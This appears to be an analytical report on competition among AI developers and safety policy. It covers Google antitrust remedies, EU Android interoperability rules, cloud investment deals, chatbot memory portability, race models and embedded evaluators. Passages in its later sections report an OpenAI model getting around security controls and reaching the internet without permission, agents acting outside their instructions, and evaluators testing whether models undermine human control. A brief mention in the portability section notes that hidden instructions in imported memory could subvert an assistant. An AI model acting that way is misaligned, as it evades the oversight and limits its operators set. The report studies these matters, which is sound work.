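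Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*), and the government filed its own in February (Bloomberg, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Google argues that sharing data with AI developers goes too far because chatbots were not part of the markets it had monopolised. The Department of Justice replies that Google itself had proposed extending the ban on exclusive deals to AI products.

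In its own appeal, the government asks for the payment ban. It argues that Google earns more from each search than its rivals and can therefore outbid them whenever a contract comes up. This is a weakness in the one-year limit, because an annual auction for the default goes to whoever can pay most, who may not have the best assistant. But a ban would also stop a newcomer's most obvious buyer from bidding against it, and some browser makers depend on the income. The court chose the smaller intervention because it could see the harm from a ban more clearly than the benefit.

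### Access to Android and to search data in Europe

The EU has gone further than the American court in opening phones to rival assistants, using the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law sets duties in advance for the largest digital platforms, so the Commission doesn't first have to prove an abuse. About 60% of European smartphone users have Android phones, on which many of the functions an assistant needs are available almost only to Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding decisions on July 16.

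One of the decisions requires Google to give other assistants the same access that Gemini has, free of charge, to eleven Android features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes. Users will be able to wake their chosen assistant by voice, let it see the screen and have it carry out a task in another app, such as ordering dinner. When Google adds a function to one of these features for itself, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time.

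Most of this must be in place by August 1, 2027, and the ability to wake different assistants with different words is due a year later. The delay matters less than it would for a rule about models, because people are slow to change phones and habits, but it is long enough for many Android users to settle on Gemini.

Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps, to assistants that meet published privacy and security standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this certification scheme for returning to Google some of the discretion that an earlier draft had removed. The Commission has limited this risk by also letting independent bodies certify assistants and by setting a four-week limit for each application. Some check is hard to avoid, because an assistant that can read a screen and operate a banking app would be very dangerous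 if someone malicious controlled it.

Under the other decision, Google must begin sharing anonymised search data in January 2027, and chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive it. The data would help an assistant find current information on the web but would help much less with writing code or reasoning through a problem, so the decision addresses only part of what makes an assistant good.

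Such rules may also delay new features for European users. In June 2026 Apple blamed EU rules for holding up its new AI version of Siri in the EU, and the Commission rejected the accusation, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. A company in a dispute with its regulator has an obvious motive to say this, but the claim is plausible because making a new feature safe for outside developers takes longer than building it for one's own assistant.

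### Cloud, chip and investment deals

The supply of computing power is much more concentrated than the supply of models. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 three companies had 74% of the world cloud market and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips used to train and run AI. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

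American and British authorities have studied these suppliers' ties to AI developers. In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares in the developers' equity or revenue and some rights to be consulted, and the developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud supplier, give the partners sensitive information and leave other developers short of computing power. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it imposed no obligations.

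Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar diagnosis in its work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. In April 2024 it described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. But when it examined individual deals, it found little it could act on. It closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 because it found that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, and it had already decided not to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in depth. The test in merger law is whether one firm has acquired control or influence over another, and a supplier can have a strong hold on a developer without meeting that test.

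Blocking large cloud companies' investments in AI developers would have been a mistake if the aim was more competition in models. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google with the help of money and computing power from large cloud companies, including Google. Without those deals, there might have been fewer independent developers at the frontier. Competition authorities would do better to target terms that stop a developer from buying elsewhere, or that give a cloud company a say over a rival's products. They can object to those terms without blocking the investment, and without knowing which developer will need to be free of them.

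### Would portable chatbot memory help?

Data portability is an obvious remedy to try for consumer assistants. ChatGPT has stored information about a long-standing user's work, family and preferences that a rival assistant does not have. A rule could require developers to hand over that information in a standard format when a user asks.

| What ties the user to an assistant | Could it move? |
|---|---|
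| Past conversations and uploaded files | Yes |
| Saved instructions and facts about the user | Yes, as text |
| Conclusions the assistant has drawn about the user | Only if the developer writes them out |
| Links to email, calendars and other apps | Only if the user grants permission again |
| Prompts and routines adjusted to one model | Partly, because another model may respond differently |
| The assistant's manner and the user's own habits | No |

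The parts of an assistant's memory that can be transferred are useful. Fradkin and colleagues improved Gemini's answers just by giving it a description of what the user liked. Any model could use such a description, so a few pages of text may provide much of the benefit of memory. People can already get some of that benefit without a law by asking one assistant to write down the information it has about them and pasting the result into another.

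Existing law leaves a gap for the most useful part of an assistant's memory. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a machine-readable form. Under official guidance, this includes data the company recorded by observing them, but not what it inferred about them. Users could therefore claim the messages they typed, but the profile an assistant built from those messages would probably fall outside the right. The DMA goes further by requiring continuous access instead of an occasional download, but it applies only to services the Commission has designated, and none of the Google services on the Commission's list is an AI assistant.

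How much a better rule would achieve depends on how much of the barrier to switching is lost memory. Suppose a user who values an hour at $15 needs three hours to teach a new assistant what the old one knew. Switching then costs $45, and if the rival is worth $2 a month more to this user, recovering that takes almost two years. A tool that cuts the work to 20 minutes would lower the cost to $5, which the user would recover in two and a half months. But a typical lead lasts seven weeks, in which the rival would bring the user only about $3 in extra value, so even easy portability would not make it worth following every change of leader.

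Continuous access could do more than a single transfer. If several assistants could read and update the same memory, under the user's control, a person could send each question to whichever assistant seemed best without giving up the others. The Android decision will provide something similar by letting an assistant read data that other apps store on the phone, if the apps and the user agree. A new assistant could then get information about the user from their calendar and notes without needing anything from the old one.

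Portability also creates privacy and security risks. A history of conversations may contain medical worries, passwords and other people's secrets, and a careless or dishonest recipient could misuse them all at once. Someone could hide instructions in an imported memory that make the new assistant misbehave. A required format would also be a heavier burden for a small developer than for OpenAI, and it could hold back new kinds of memory. If moving becomes easy, users can take their histories from small assistants to ChatGPT as well as the other way round.

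Earlier remedies suggest that removing an obstacle helps most when people already want to switch. Phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers, and losing the number had been the main obstacle for many of them. The effect of a choice screen depends even more on which rivals people already know. In Russia, a 2017 settlement required Google to offer a choice of search engine on Android phones, and Yandex, which almost every Russian knew, gained a great deal. The EU had a similar screen, but no rival there was nearly as well known, and Google kept the great majority of searches. A choice screen for assistants on Android would probably help ChatGPT most, making Gemini's position on phones less secure and the consumer market as a whole more concentrated.

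In the search-engine experiment, too, trying Bing persuaded more people to use it than a menu of search engines did. Assistants remember things about their users, which makes them harder to leave than search engines, so portability should matter more for them. But portability doesn't help someone who has never tried a rival and sees no reason to.

An authority could test whether a portability rule would help before writing one. It could ask a developer to give randomly chosen newcomers a tool that imports their history from another assistant, a free month of its paid service, both, or neither, and then count how many were still using the service three months later. If 5% stayed without the tool and 7% stayed with it, a trial with about 2,200 people in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. If the tool helped retain people only when combined with the free month, unfamiliarity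 would be the larger obstacle, and a portability rule alone would change little.

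## What this means for influence over AI safety

People who want developers to build AI more safely often have to decide whom to influence before they know which developer will matter most. An engineer who joins Anthropic's safety team can change what Anthropic does, but much of that effort may be wasted if the model that causes harm comes from OpenAI or Moonshot. Someone who works on a law that covers every developer doesn't have to pick one, but will probably have less effect on each.

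Safety leverage is the ability to change how safely people build or use AI by acting on, or through, developers that matter. A developer can matter because it has the most capable models, the most users, or rivals that copy it. Different developers can lead in different ways. For example, OpenAI leads among consumers, while Anthropic probably leads in business spending.

| Route | Developers it reaches | Does it mean picking one? |
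|---|---|---|
| Working at or funding a developer | That one, and any that copy it | Yes |
| Buyers' demands | Those that want the buyer's money | No, since buyers can switch |
| Outside evaluation | Those that let evaluators in | Partly, since evaluators can work at several |
| Law | All those within the law's reach | No |

### When it pays to back one developer

Suppose one programme would improve safety by 10 units at a single developer, and another, at the same cost, would improve it by 4 units at every developer. Suppose also that exactly one developer will turn out to matter, and that the first programme has a probability *p* of being at that developer. The first programme is then worth 10*p* units on average and the second is worth 4, so the first is better only if *p* is above 40%.

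The first programme is worth 5 units at a 50% chance, which is about the highest anyone could justify for a current leader over half a year. If the work takes several years to produce results and three developers are equally likely to matter by then, the programme is worth only 3.3 units. Backing one developer therefore suits quick projects better than slow ones such as training new researchers.

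The example leaves out the effect of the chosen developer on its rivals. If they adopt a fraction *k* of whatever it does, the first programme is worth

10*p* + 10*k*(1 − *p*)

With *k* at 20%, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. But a stronger developer may also make its rivals hurry. If that reduces safety by 2 units whichever developer ends up mattering, and nobody copies anything, the threshold rises from 40% to 60%. With both copying and hurrying, it is 50%.

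The example also assumes that only one developer matters. If harm comes from whichever developer is least careful, improving the others achieves nothing. If three developers have safety levels of 50, 60 and 70, adding 10 units to the best leaves the lowest level at 50, while adding 4 to each raises it to 54. Finally, the example assumes an early choice that can't be changed. A security engineer can change employers once it becomes clearer who is ahead, so a wrong first guess matters less than the formula implies.

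### The case for a safety-focused developer

Anthropic's founders bet that the copying effect would be large. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it, so a careful developer that also succeeds commercially can lower the risk from the whole industry. Other companies can use the safety methods it publishes, they have to match its practices to attract the best staff, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee all of them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

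The most specific evidence in the essay concerns hiring. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a large stake in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

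Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

Critics think the harm from speeding up AI development outweighs the benefit of pulling other developers toward safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that its safety standard is still far too low to justify this. Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The case for being first is weaker if a company in second place has much of the influence.

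The two sides disagree mainly about what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic. Claude models have seldom been far ahead of the rest. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for about three quarters of the time up to June 2026, so removing Claude from the index would leave the frontier unchanged on most dates. Mowshowitz worries that having Anthropic close behind made OpenAI move faster, and the index can't show whether it did.

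### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the standard mathematical model of why close rivals might neglect safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

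A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. When *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and that is also the value it expects from winning. If it holds back, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety pays if

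*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than Δ / *e* (or 1, if that is smaller) without letting the follower overtake it. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster if *e* = 0.2 | Disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Disaster if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
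| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In this model, a close race is dangerous even if the rivals only mildly dislike each other. Adding teams increases the danger because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between first and second is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Without this information, a team can't calculate how much safety it has to give up to win.

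The percentages are not forecasts for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because nobody can convert a two-point gap on Epoch AI's index into a value of Δ. The model also assumes that there is a single prize, that each developer chooses its safety level only once, that no laws apply, and that no customers leave after an accident.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that markets, liability and regulation normally give companies reasons to make products safe. They argued that rivals can cooperate if they trust each other, share the gains, and have little to gain from cheating or lose if another company cheats. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a race with many steps, in which an unsafe developer risks setbacks. In this model, if someone can win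 quickly, developers that ignore safety win, and regulation can help. If the race is long, regulation helps only under some conditions, and can even prevent developers from taking worthwhile risks.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long the race lasts. Amodei and the critics both believe AI has begun to speed up its own development, which would make the original model more relevant. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

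### Few developers or many

A market with only a few frontier developers is easier to oversee. Connecting every pair of developers by an agreement would take three agreements for three developers, but 1,081 for the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026. Good evaluators are scarce, and putting a team of six at each developer would take 18 people for three developers and 282 for all 47.

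Having only a few leading developers also makes public agreement easier. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. But competition law is meant to prevent the kind of agreement in which rivals hold back their products. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that prompted the endorsements, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

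Concentration is also dangerous, because a company with most of the market can resist regulators and decide alone what counts as safe enough, and a flaw in its model reaches almost everyone at once. The race model leaves these dangers out, since the only drawback it counts when one team wins safely is the losers' enmity. Someone who fears an accident will favor a single careful leader more than someone who fears what that leader could do with its power.

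### Whether customers reward safety

Developers would have less reason to cut safety if customers paid for it. In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, 46% of organisations moving to a new model gave security and safety as a reason, slightly more than gave price (44%), performance (42%) or expanded capabilities (41%). This may suggest that customers will pay for safety, but "security and safety" can mean keeping the company's own data private, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic.

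Customers' choices since then are mixed evidence of whether they care about safety. Many people moved to Claude in March 2026 after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, so some consumers do act on a developer's conduct, at least when it is in the news. But software developers moved most of their token usage on OpenRouter to open-weight models that year, even though anyone can remove the safeguards from such models. Price and quality gave them good reasons to switch, and concerns about safety evidently did not stop them.

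Investors may be more tolerant of caution than developers fear. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced a delay in training. One morning's rise is weak evidence, particularly because the share price had been volatile since the company went public earlier that month.

Customers may also pay too little for safety, even if they understand it, because an accident can harm other people too. Suppose a safer model cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, and an accident would cost the customer $1 million and other people $50 million. The safer model is worth $10,000 a year to the customer and $500,000 to everyone else. The customer will pay for its own benefit but has no commercial reason to pay for the benefit to others.

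Employees have put more visible pressure on developers than customers have. In July 2026, 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

### What one developer's delay achieves

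Anthropic tried slowing down on its own that autumn. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He attributed neither step to an accident, whereas OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

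In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it trains in January can use improvements that the November version would have lacked.

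Waiting periods do more because they slow the feedback from each model to the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found somewhat longer delays for a later milestone, superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power a developer may spend on making models more capable.

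| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland), 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
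| Cap of 15% of computing power on capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" (Larsen and Dean) |

The estimates for waiting periods come from one model of how AI speeds up its own progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement throughout the period of fastest progress. According to Gould and Bostock, even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

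Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two for alignment research (work on making models pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean think even the year their cap would gain is probably too short to prevent disaster, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

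These figures measure only time, but a delay can have other benefits. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work could make a dangerous model harder to steal even if the model arrived no later.

A developer can lose a lot by delaying, though. A six-week delay uses up most of a typical model's seven-week lead but postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The Straits Times saw the same pressure to avoid delay in Anthropic's choice of 14 days, when Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. A developer that expects its rivals to wait too loses much less by waiting.

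Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States can't do it without an international agreement.

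### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The agreements with outside evaluators are the best recent test of whether one developer can get others to follow its lead. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. The developers then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

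Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand the removal of information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified.

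OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, covering four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that gets four months and limited access to study whether models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research is allowed to explain the limits of its access publicly, which makes it harder for OpenAI to present a partial check as a full one.

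NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted part of Anthropic's practice within about two months, so *k* in the earlier formula looks greater than zero and well below one. Even that may overstate Anthropic's influence. Reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions had been appearing every week or two since late August, and most were about OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to invite outsiders in.

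An evaluator can also have access to a developer without having authority over it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take back. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address part of the criticism by banning vetoes. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and METR can't stop a release.

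Evaluators still depend less on predicting which developer will lead than people who work at a single developer do. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and what its staff learn at one may help them know what to look for at the other, whichever is ahead next year.

### Rules for every developer

Amodei wants the law to require what Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. The essay proposes five elements for an American law on frontier AI:

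- risk assessments by the developer,
- testing by government agencies or licensed organisations,
- embedded evaluators,
- a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one,
- pacing the frontier, so that work on safety has time to keep up with new capabilities.

The essay also proposes giving the government the power to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

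VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They also reported the main objection, from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that such rules impose fixed costs that a large developer can absorb but makers of small custom models can't.

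Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. Audits costing $50 million a year would equal about 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Whether start-ups would have to pay depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and most small custom models would fall below a well-drawn threshold. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, which a threshold could exempt.

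Some of Amodei's proposals are odd choices for a company seeking protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that states should stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a developer from being sued. Rules can still favour large companies, whatever their authors intend. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't a reason to reject every measure the two companies support.

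The European Union already has binding rules for every company that sells general-purpose models there. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing access to the European market would hurt OpenAI far more than a fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue, which would be about $390 million, or four days of that year's spending.

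These powers don't depend on which developer is ahead. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which matters if the danger comes from models that developers use privately to build their successors. Amodei's proposals would cover internal use too.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

Whatever a leading developer does to make its own models safe gives only temporary protection. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. If Anthropic or OpenAI blocks its model from helping with cyberattacks, someone can probably download a model of similar ability about four months later and remove whatever safeguards it has.

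A leader that slows down may shorten its lead or leave it unchanged. If followers make progress independently, a six-week delay at the frontier cuts a 17-week lead to 11 weeks. If they depend on the leader, they slow down too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect some dependence, because Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and could steal American models and methods. A slower American frontier would give them less to learn from. The case for slowing down without China depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from these sources, and nobody has published a good measure of that.

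How useful a four-month lead is depends on the danger. Four months is long enough to fix many of the software flaws that a new model can find, if the developer gives defenders access first, but much too short to develop most defences against a new biological weapon. Even the first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months after the virus's genome was published.
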